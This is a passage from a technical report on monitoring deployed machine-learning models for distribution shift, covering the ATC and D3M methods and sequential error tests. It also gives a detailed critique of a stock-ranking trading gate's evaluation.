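| Signal | AUROC, distorted photographs | AUROC, permuted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.998 | 0.500 |
| ATC | 0.998 | 0.500 |
| Disagreement between two networks | 0.999 | 0.500 |
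| Average predicted loss | 0.982 | 0.500 |
| Actual errors | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Average confidence ranks the batches almost perfectly, although it is far off as an estimate of accuracy. A deployer who only wants to know which week was worst could use it, but one who must keep accuracy above 80% needs a method like ATC. Neither method worked on the stocks, where confidence was defined from the predicted errors. ATC had an AUROC of 0.474 for detecting bad days, and average confidence had 0.435.

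Garg and colleagues also proved that their method must sometimes fail. Without restrictions on the classifier, unlabelled data can determine its accuracy only if the assumptions about the shift leave a single possible P(y | x) in the new setting. Otherwise, the same unlabelled data may fit several kinds of shift, each implying a different accuracy.

Consider a clinic where half the patients have a disease. A spot appears on the scans of 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, and the classifier reports disease whenever it finds a spot. It is right 80% of the time. At a second clinic, the share of scans with a spot is 42% instead of 60%. There are at least two explanations:

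- Covariate shift: a spot means what it did before, so 75% of patients with a spot are sick, as are 12.5% of those without one. The accuracy is now 82%.
- Label shift: the disease looks the same but is rarer, at 20% of patients. The accuracy is now 74%, and only 43% of patients with a spot are sick.

The clinic can't determine which explanation is true from the scans alone, however many it collects. Label shift changes the relation between input and outcome, so it is a regime change as this report uses the term, and here it also changes the distribution of inputs. An alarm that monitors inputs would go off at the second clinic, but it wouldn't show whether the classifier had improved or got worse. To find out, the clinic needs some diagnoses or a reason to believe that only one explanation is plausible.

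### Monitoring disagreement in deployed models

Another approach is to check whether models disagree more than usual on a new batch. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version called D3M that doesn't need the training data after deployment. A hospital may be unable, or not allowed, to keep those data on the device that runs the model.

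D3M works in three stages:

1. Training: the engineer trains a network whose last layer has a probability distribution over its outputs, so that the monitor can sample many alternative sets of predictions.
2. Calibration: the monitor draws many batches from held-out data of the original kind. For each batch, it finds the sampled set that disagrees most often with the network's main predictions, and records that disagreement rate.
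3. Deployment: the monitor makes the same calculation for each batch of new inputs. It raises an alarm if the rate is above, say, the 90th percentile of the recorded rates.

If 90% of calibration batches have a maximum disagreement of 12% or less, a new batch with 20% triggers the alarm. About one batch in ten will trigger it even when the inputs haven't changed.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets where the model was known to do worse after the shift. The heart-disease data come from different hospitals, CIFAR-10.1 is a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set, and Camelyon17 contains microscope slides from different hospitals. The table gives the share of new batches that each method flagged at a target false-alarm rate of 10%. Detectron, a 2023 method, fine-tunes networks to disagree on the new batch while agreeing on the training data.

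| Data | Batch size | D3M | Detectron | Deep ensemble | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 10 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Heart disease | 50 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 50 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Camelyon17 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

Disagreement between models can reveal changes that the Mahalanobis distance misses. In the CIFAR-10.1 rows, the new photographs were so similar to the old ones that the distance flagged almost none of the batches, but the models disagreed about the new photographs more often than about the old ones. D3M roughly matched Detectron without using the training data, but it was less stable. On the heart-disease data, its detection rate with batches of 50 had a standard deviation of 0.33 across ten runs. With batches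 of 20, its average rate was only 0.25, lower than with batches of 10.

Another test of D3M used hospital records to predict whether patients would die within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little or no accuracy over the following years, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. A model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 lost accuracy when older patients were added to the test data, and all the methods raised alarms. The first result is more useful, because frequent false alarms would lead hospital staff to ignore the monitor.

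D3M's alarm is closer to a measure of parameter uncertainty for a whole batch than to a measure of regime uncertainty. In Nguyen and colleagues' theory, a shift counts as deteriorating if some other model fits the old data well enough but disagrees with the deployed model more often on the new data. The old data are then not enough to determine how well the deployed model is doing. With a very flexible family of models, most shifts meet this definition, including some that are harmless. The proof that the definition matches a real loss of accuracy assumes that disagreement rises enough and that the correct labelling rule stays the same, so it doesn't cover concept shift.

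The alarm also responds to noise. Samples from the last layer mostly agree, so Nguyen and colleagues adjust the probabilities with a temperature setting and then draw each label at random from them. For an image with even odds between two classes, about half the draws will differ from the main prediction even if the parameters are known perfectly. A batch of familiar but ambiguous images could therefore set off the alarm.

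### Tests that use outcomes

A monitor with a 10% false-alarm rate that runs every day will raise about three false alarms a month. Sequential tests avoid this by controlling the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period. Podkopaev and Ramdas proposed one for deployed models in *Tracking the Risk of a Deployed Model and Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2021). Nguyen and colleagues note that this test needs the true labels, either immediately or after a delay.

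With labels, a test can track errors directly, so harmless shifts need not trigger it. For example, a monitor can use a simple betting rule. Suppose the portal's topic classifier made errors on 10% of articles in validation, and the highest acceptable error rate is 15%. The monitor starts with one point. Each time an editor checks an article, the monitor doubles its points if the classifier was wrong and multiplies them by 14/17, or about 0.82, if it was right.

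At an error rate of 15%, the expected multiplier is 0.15 × 2 + 0.85 × 14/17 = 1, and at lower error rates it is below 1. So if the chance of an error never exceeds 15%, the points don't grow on average, and the probability that they ever reach 20 is at most 1 in 20. The portal can therefore check after every article for years with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the error rate rises to 30%, the points typically reach 20 after about 42 checked articles, and if it rises to 50%, after about 12.

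A houseboat supplement that raises the error rate only to 12% would change the inputs greatly, but this test would probably never trigger. That is the right result if the portal's only requirement is to stay within the 15% limit.

The guarantee holds only if the chance of an error stays within the limit at every step, whatever happened before. Overlapping stock returns violate this condition even when the ranker's long-run error rate is within the limit. They also cause errors in a change-point model.

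A rise in errors does not prove that the regime has changed. The classifier might be receiving more articles of a kind it never learned, which is covariate shift, or more articles that nobody could classify. A regime can also change without raising the total error. If the reader loses interest in lighthouses and takes up houseboats at the same time, the ranker's new mistakes on one topic may replace old mistakes on the other. Sanderink cites a 2023 result by Hinder and colleagues that no method based only on a model's losses can detect every real drift.

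### What an alarm justifies

A change in the inputs or in disagreement is a good reason to obtain labels sooner. The portal could ask an editor to check 50 articles from the new batch and stop the classifier if it got ten or more wrong. If the true error rate were still 10%, this rule would stop the classifier by mistake about 2% of the time. If the rate had risen to 30%, the rule would fail to stop the classifier about 4% of the time. An input alarm alone doesn't justify discarding the old training data, since the old relation between inputs and labels may still hold. The deployer still has to check outcomes even if no alarm sounds.

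An accuracy estimate from unlabelled data can support a decision when the deployer knows what kind of shift to expect. A clinic that has replaced its camera still sees the same patients with the same diseases, so a low ATC estimate is a reasonable basis for suspending the classifier until doctors have checked some cases. A high estimate would be a poor basis for continuing to use a fraud model, because fraudsters have an incentive to make the old signs of honesty misleading.

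If confirmed errors exceed the tolerated rate, the deployer is justified in stopping the model, whatever the cause. The deployer can then decide whether to keep the old data by checking where errors have risen. If they have risen only on unfamiliar inputs, the old data are probably still valid and the model needs more examples of the new kind. If they have also risen on familiar inputs, either the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed or the outcomes have become noisier.

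Sanderink's early alarm for a stock ranker uses the returns from the first five days. The 20-day returns don't exist yet, so the deployer can't pay anyone to label the data early.

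## A stock ranker: deciding when to stop trading, and what it earned

Every trading day, Sanderink's ranker scores up to 100 US companies linked to artificial intelligence. The scores are meant to predict which stocks will do best over the next 20 trading days. A simulated portfolio buys the ten highest-ranked stocks and sells short the ten lowest, so it makes money if the top ten beat the bottom ten, whatever the market does.

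The ranker's RankIC averaged 0.072 in the development period, from 2016 to 2023, and 0.010 in the 14 held-out months, from January 2024 to February 2025. Sanderink attributes the fall to a regime change during the AI rally of 2024, when market leadership moved between groups of AI stocks.

The system has two controls. A cap cuts a stock's position by 30% if its predicted ranking error is among the highest 15% that day. A gate determines whether the whole strategy trades at all.

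### Building the gate

The gate turns three measurements into one score:

1. Performance: take each day's RankIC once its 20-day wait is over, and compute a moving average in which a result's weight halves every 30 trading days.
2. Drift: combine how far the model's inputs are from their averages over the past year (40%), how much today's scores differ from those of the past 60 days (30%), and how closely the stocks have been moving together (30%).
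3. Disagreement: measure how differently a second ranker orders the same stocks.
4. Standardisation: express each measurement as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below its own past average.
5. Health index: compute s = z(performance) − 0.3 z(drift) − 0.3 z(disagreement), then convert it to a number between 0 and 1 with 1/(1 + e^(−s)).
6. Threshold: subtract 0.3 from the health index, divide by 0.4 and limit the result to the range from 0 to 1. Trade if this gate score is at least 0.2, and otherwise hold cash.

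Suppose performance is 0.2 standard deviations below its average, drift is 1.0 above and disagreement is 0.5 above. Then s is −0.65, the health index is 0.34 and the gate score is 0.11, so the strategy stops trading. Without the two penalties, the gate score would be 0.38 and trading would continue.

The gate compares the ranker's recent performance with its past performance, so it can close while recent RankICs are still positive. It doesn't estimate the probability that a regime has ended, as a change-point model does. In 2018, the gate was closed on 62% of days even though the average RankIC was a healthy 0.088.

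The gate is also slow. Suppose the RankIC drops from a steady 0.10 to −0.05 for every ranking made from today on. The first bad result arrives after 20 trading days, and the moving average takes about 48 more to reach zero. That is over three months, although the gate might close earlier because its threshold is relative.

### How well it seemed to work

Sanderink scored the gate on how well it separated good days from bad ones, where a good day has a positive matured RankIC. The table compares the gate with two measures of market volatility. The VIX is an index of the volatility investors expect in US stocks, and its percentile ranks today's value against those of the past year.

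| Signal | AUROC, all days | AUROC, held-out days |
|---|---|---|
| Health index | 0.721 | 0.750 |
| Performance average alone | 0.715 | 0.698 |
| Recent market volatility | 0.596 | 0.569 |
| VIX percentile | 0.449 | 0.504 |

The results overlap so much that the 284 held-out days provide only about as much information as 14 independent observations. The 95% interval for the held-out value of 0.750 runs from 0.624 to 0.845, so it is unclear whether the penalties helped on those days. Over all days, the penalties added almost nothing.

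Drift gave some early warning, with an AUROC of 0.637 for predicting whether the performance average would be in its lowest 30% ten trading days later. Disagreement between the two rankers scored 0.497 on the same test, no better than chance. But when Sanderink combined drift with the performance average to raise alarms sooner, the median gain was zero days.

At the 0.2 threshold, the gate sorted the 2,218 days as follows:

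| | Good days | Bad days | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traded | 937 | 234 | 80% |
| Skipped | 527 | 520 | 50% |
| All days | 1,464 | 754 | 66% |

The gate skipped 69% of the bad days, which raised the share of good days from 66% of all days to 80% of traded days. But it skipped nearly half of all days, and only 49.7% of those were bad. The July preprint incorrectly reports this figure, the bad-day precision, as 80%. Skipping the same number of days at random would give an average precision of 34%.

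### A label the deployer already knows

A more serious problem with these results is that each day's label describes a ranking made 20 trading days earlier. The label for 30 June, for example, records whether the ranking from about 1 June worked, but a position opened on 30 June depends on returns in July.

Sanderink's February preprint takes the label from RankICs whose returns were complete by the date in question, and the July version gives it the same 20-day lag. The gate's performance average uses those same RankICs, so the AUROC of 0.721 mostly measures how well an average of past results matches the latest one, which a deployer could look up to get a perfect score.

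The match is close because rankings made a day apart share 19 of their 20 days of returns. The correlation between neighbouring matured RankICs is about 0.87. If it shrinks by the same factor with each extra day, it falls to 0.06 after 20 days, which is the gap between the latest result the gate can use and the ranking it is applied to.

Sanderink also tested the health index against the RankIC that each day's own ranking later achieved, and the AUROC was 0.523. This suggests that the rankings on traded days succeeded about as often as on any other day, roughly 66% of the time instead of 80%. The same problem affects a later step that converts the health index into a probability of a good day. The probabilities are well calibrated, but they mostly concern a ranking from a month ago.

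In reply, Sanderink accepts that the headline AUROC mainly measures persistence. The July preprint argues that the gate is meant to follow regimes, not forecast single days, and should be judged by the tests on returns and market episodes. This argument has some merit, because a day's RankIC is so noisy that even a perfect regime detector would have a modest AUROC. But if bad regimes lasted much longer than the 20-day lag, a gate that followed them should still score clearly above 0.523.

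### How long a decline takes to detect

Another calculation in the July preprint helps to explain the weak result. Sanderink estimated how long it would take to detect a fall of 0.028 in the average RankIC. One day's RankIC has a standard deviation of about 0.11, so with independent days the fall would equal two standard errors after about 60 days:

(2 × 0.108 / 0.028)² ≈ 60

Overlapping returns make each day much less informative. With a correlation of 0.847 between neighbouring days, the wait grows by a factor of (1 + 0.847)/(1 − 0.847), or about 12. The wait given in the preprint is 722 trading days, nearly three years.

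Sanderink concludes that this set of stocks can't support more ambitious systems, such as a program that moves money between strategies, but argues that the result doesn't count against the gate. The result seems relevant to the gate too. The fall from 0.072 to 0.010 in 2024 was about twice as large, but by the same formula it would still take about 147 trading days, or seven months, to detect. A moving average with a 30-day half-life reacts sooner, but it also reacts to chance, which may be why the gate was closed for so much of 2018.

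### What the gate did to returns

The ungated portfolio's reported returns averaged 7.2% a month over 109 months, with a standard deviation of 9.1%. Dividing the average by the standard deviation gives a monthly Sharpe ratio, and multiplying that by √12 gives a yearly figure of about 2.7. By comparison, an asset that returns 5% a year above cash with a volatility of 18% has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.28.

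The February preprint reports returns inconsistently. Sanderink gives the full system a Sharpe ratio of 1.877 in the abstract and 0.884 in the introduction. The July preprint keeps the higher set of figures and explains which series each figure comes from. The results are still not fully consistent, because in a comparison with the second ranker the gated strategy has a held-out Sharpe ratio of 1.017, higher than that of any gated policy in the main table.

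These are the July figures. "Volatility sizing" gives steadier stocks more weight. Drawdown is the largest fall from a peak during the 2024 rotation.

| Policy | Sharpe, 90 months | Sharpe, 5 held-out months | Drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate, equal weights | 2.730 | 1.650 | 7.4% |
| No gate, volatility sizing | 2.614 | 1.603 | 8.8% |
| Gate, equal weights | 1.928 | −0.322 | 7.4% |
| Gate, volatility sizing | 1.886 | 0.375 | 8.4% |
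| Gate, cap | 1.702 | 0.731 | 6.3% |
| Gate, volatility sizing, cap | 1.877 | 0.925 | 6.7% |

With equal weights, adding the gate lowered the Sharpe ratio from 2.730 to 1.928. The ungated portfolio made money in 83% of months, so a gate that closes nearly half the time was bound to skip many profitable months.

A useful comparison is a gate that opens at random. If a coin with probability p of "open" decides each month whether to trade, a monthly Sharpe ratio of S becomes, on average,

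√p × S / √(1 + (1 − p)S²)

The ungated portfolio's monthly Sharpe ratio is 2.730/√12, or 0.788. If the gate was open in 52.8% of months, the same as its share of days, random switching would give a yearly ratio of about 1.74. The real gate's ratio of 1.928 is slightly higher, but a Sharpe ratio estimated from 90 months has a standard error of about 0.4, so the returns don't show that the gate chose its months better than random switching would have.

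The gate didn't reduce the drawdown either, which was 7.4% with equal weights both with and without the gate. The full system's improvement to 6.7% seems to come from the cap, since the gate with volatility sizing had a drawdown of 8.4% before the cap was added. However, the drawdown figures rest on just three monthly returns. Sanderink also didn't test the cap without the gate, so the table can't show whether using both controls is better than using only the cap.

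The held-out ratios are even less certain. With only five monthly returns, their standard error is about 1.6, which is larger than the gap between 0.375 and 0.925. Sanderink therefore gives no confidence intervals for them and warns against using them to rank the policies. The full system would also have missed the held-out target of 1.5, but that target was set only for the ungated portfolio.

Sanderink defends the gate as insurance against periods when the ranking fails and the portfolio loses money too. Over the full 14-month held-out period, however, the ungated portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 2.34 even though the average RankIC was close to zero. RankIC covers the whole ranked list, but the portfolio holds only the 20 stocks at its ends. One month also returned 64%, and without it the average monthly return would have been about 7.4% instead of 11.4%. A gate that follows RankIC can therefore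 close while the portfolio is doing well.

The July preprint also suggests that a firm could move the money to other strategies when the gate closes. This would lower the cost of closing it, but in the tests the money sits in cash.

### Turning exposure down gradually

A gate can also scale all positions in proportion to its score. Sanderink tested this continuous throttle and counts it as a failure. It reduced the drawdown in the 2024 rotation by roughly 60%, but its held-out Sharpe ratio was −0.34, compared with 0.925 for the full system. In the preprint, Sanderink attributes the poor result to the throttle keeping positions small during the recovery.

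That comparison isn't quite fair, because the full system also has volatility sizing and the cap. The on-off gate by itself scored −0.322, practically the same as the throttle, and it didn't reduce the drawdown. These results don't establish that switching trading off is better than turning it down.

Another rule in the test multiplied every stock's score by one number based on recent performance. It matched the equal-weight gate exactly. As Sanderink acknowledges, it had to, because multiplying all scores by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged.

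### An alarm after five days

The gate's biggest weakness is the 20-day wait. The July preprint shortens it by checking each ranking against the first five days of returns. This partial RankIC is noisier than the full one but is available 15 trading days earlier.

The alarm smooths the partial RankICs with a half-life of ten trading days and adds up shortfalls in a running total, a method called CUSUM (cumulative sum):

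new total = max(0, old total + normal level − latest reading − allowance)

The allowance, half a standard deviation, stops small dips from building up. Suppose the normal level is 0.07, the allowance is 0.05 and the alarm sounds when the total reaches 0.50. A reading of −0.08 adds 0.10 to the total, so five such readings in a row trigger the alarm. A normal reading of 0.07 subtracts 0.05.

Sanderink tested the alarm on 39 breaks. A break starts when the five-day average RankIC falls below its 30th percentile from the development period and stays there for at least three days. The alarm's AUROC was 0.796, compared with 0.714 for the gate's performance average. On held-out data, the figures were 0.775 and 0.685.

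The preprint classifies a break as concept shift if the inputs showed no unusual drift in the preceding 20 days. On these breaks the alarm had an AUROC of 0.760, while the drift measure had 0.393. As Sanderink points out, the drift measure was bound to do badly because the breaks were chosen for their lack of drift. The alarm's score doesn't have this problem, because the classification didn't use partial RankICs. But a run of bad luck could also meet the definition, so some of these breaks may not be regime changes.

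In the development period, the alarm caught 10 of 21 concept-shift breaks, and the performance average caught 5 at the same false-alarm rate. For the breaks that both caught (at most five), the alarm came a median of 25 trading days earlier. Early returns can directly account for only 15 of those days. The rest probably comes from shorter smoothing and the running total, which a deployer could also apply to 20-day returns.

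Some of the alarm's success also comes from overlap, because the first five days are part of the 20-day return that defines a break. Even if daily returns were independent, the five-day and 20-day returns would have a correlation of 0.5. But a trader who sees the alarm has already lost money on those five days, so the alarm is only useful if it predicts the following 15. The preprint doesn't test this separately, and its comparison of returns doesn't include a policy that uses the alarm.

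Even so, the approach is promising because it addresses the gate's main weakness and uses outcomes, so the limit on input-only alarms doesn't apply. A fair trial would close the portfolio when the alarm sounds and compare the results with the ungated portfolio.

### Eight market episodes

Sanderink examined five periods of market stress and three calmer ones to check that the gate wasn't tuned to 2024 alone. The gate is counted as correct if its average score is at least 0.2 when the average RankIC is positive, or below 0.2 when that average is negative. The alternative rule stops trading if the VIX percentile is above 67 on more than half of the days.

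| Period | Average RankIC | Days gate closed | Gate | VIX rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.088 | 62% | Right | Right |
| 2019 | 0.122 | 15% | Right | Wrong |
| Covid recovery, Jun–Dec 2020 | 0.062 | 47% | Right | Right |
| Meme stocks, Jan–Sep 2021 | −0.040 | 73% | Wrong | Right |
| Inflation shock, Jan–Jun 2022 | −0.024 | 86% | Right | Right |
| Jan–Jun 2023 | 0.104 | 11% | Right | Wrong |
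| Late rate rises, Jul–Dec 2023 | 0.034 | 40% | Right | Wrong |
| AI rotation, Mar–Jul 2024 | −0.013 | 76% | Right | Right |

The gate was right in seven periods and the VIX rule in five, the same number as always trading. Judging the gate by whether it was closed on most days, as for the VIX rule, makes it right in 2021 and wrong in 2018, so its total stays at seven.

This is the best evidence that the gate follows long spells of good and bad ranking. A 20-day lag matters less over periods of five months or more than it does for a single day. But there are only eight periods, all hand-picked, and Sanderink describes the panel's value as mainly qualitative. In the five stress periods, the gate and the VIX rule were each right four times. A verdict can also count as correct despite a large cost, as in 2018.

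The VIX figures look doubtful. The preprint gives an average percentile of 97.1% for the first six months of 2023, but the index fell from above 20 to below 15 over that period, which was low compared with the previous year. If the percentile was miscalculated, the VIX rule's false alarms may come from errors in the data, and its AUROC of 0.449 is unreliable too.

The gate later had a small live trial in April 2026, when the ranker's weekly RankIC was −0.604 after a broad tariff announcement. The gate score was 0.330 that week and fell to 0.247 the next, but it never went below 0.2, so the gate would have stayed open. Other alerts, based on changes in the inputs and on recent weekly results, cut the simulated positions to about 15% of their normal size. Sanderink draws no conclusions about performance from this episode because it covers only four weekly signals and the trading records had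 errors.

### Tests of the portfolio and the hand-picked stock list

The July preprint includes a long set of statistical tests, all on the ungated portfolio. They ask whether the ranker's returns could be due to chance or to known patterns in the market:

- Shuffling: Sanderink randomly reassigned each day's returns among the stocks 5,000 times. No shuffle matched the ranker's average RankIC over the full period, and 77 did in the held-out months (p = 0.015).
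- Choice of model: the result survived corrections for having picked the best of five versions of the ranker.
- Known factors: after allowing for five standard stock-market factors, an unexplained return of 87.4% a year remained. Adding a factor for AI stocks reduced it to 78.4%.

The ranker passed these tests, but they don't measure whether the gate or the cap added anything. An unexplained return of 87% a year is also high enough to warrant checking the simulation for errors.

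Sanderink identifies the list of eligible companies as a likely source of bias. Sanderink chose them knowing which firms had become important in AI by 2022 to 2024, but the simulation uses the list from 2016 onward. A firm that looked promising in 2017 and then faded may never have made the list. Buying rising stocks is safer when many future failures are missing, though the portfolio also loses the chance to sell them short. Shuffling can't reveal this bias, because every shuffle uses the same list.

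The ranker also missed its own held-out target, with a median RankIC of 0.017 against a required 0.04. Sanderink designed the system after seeing the kind of failure that occurred in 2024, so the held-out period wasn't a complete surprise. The simulation charges 0.1% per side for trading but leaves out the fees for borrowing stocks to sell short, which the preprint puts at 3% to 8% a year for hard-to-borrow stocks.

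Other researchers can try the method on their own data. The Sanderink deposit for the February preprint links to a code repository, and a separate software package implements the error predictor. But the stock data and the stored results are private, so other researchers can't reproduce the exact figures. A more informative replication would use a broad list of stocks fixed in advance and test the portfolio with the gate alone, the cap alone, both, and neither.
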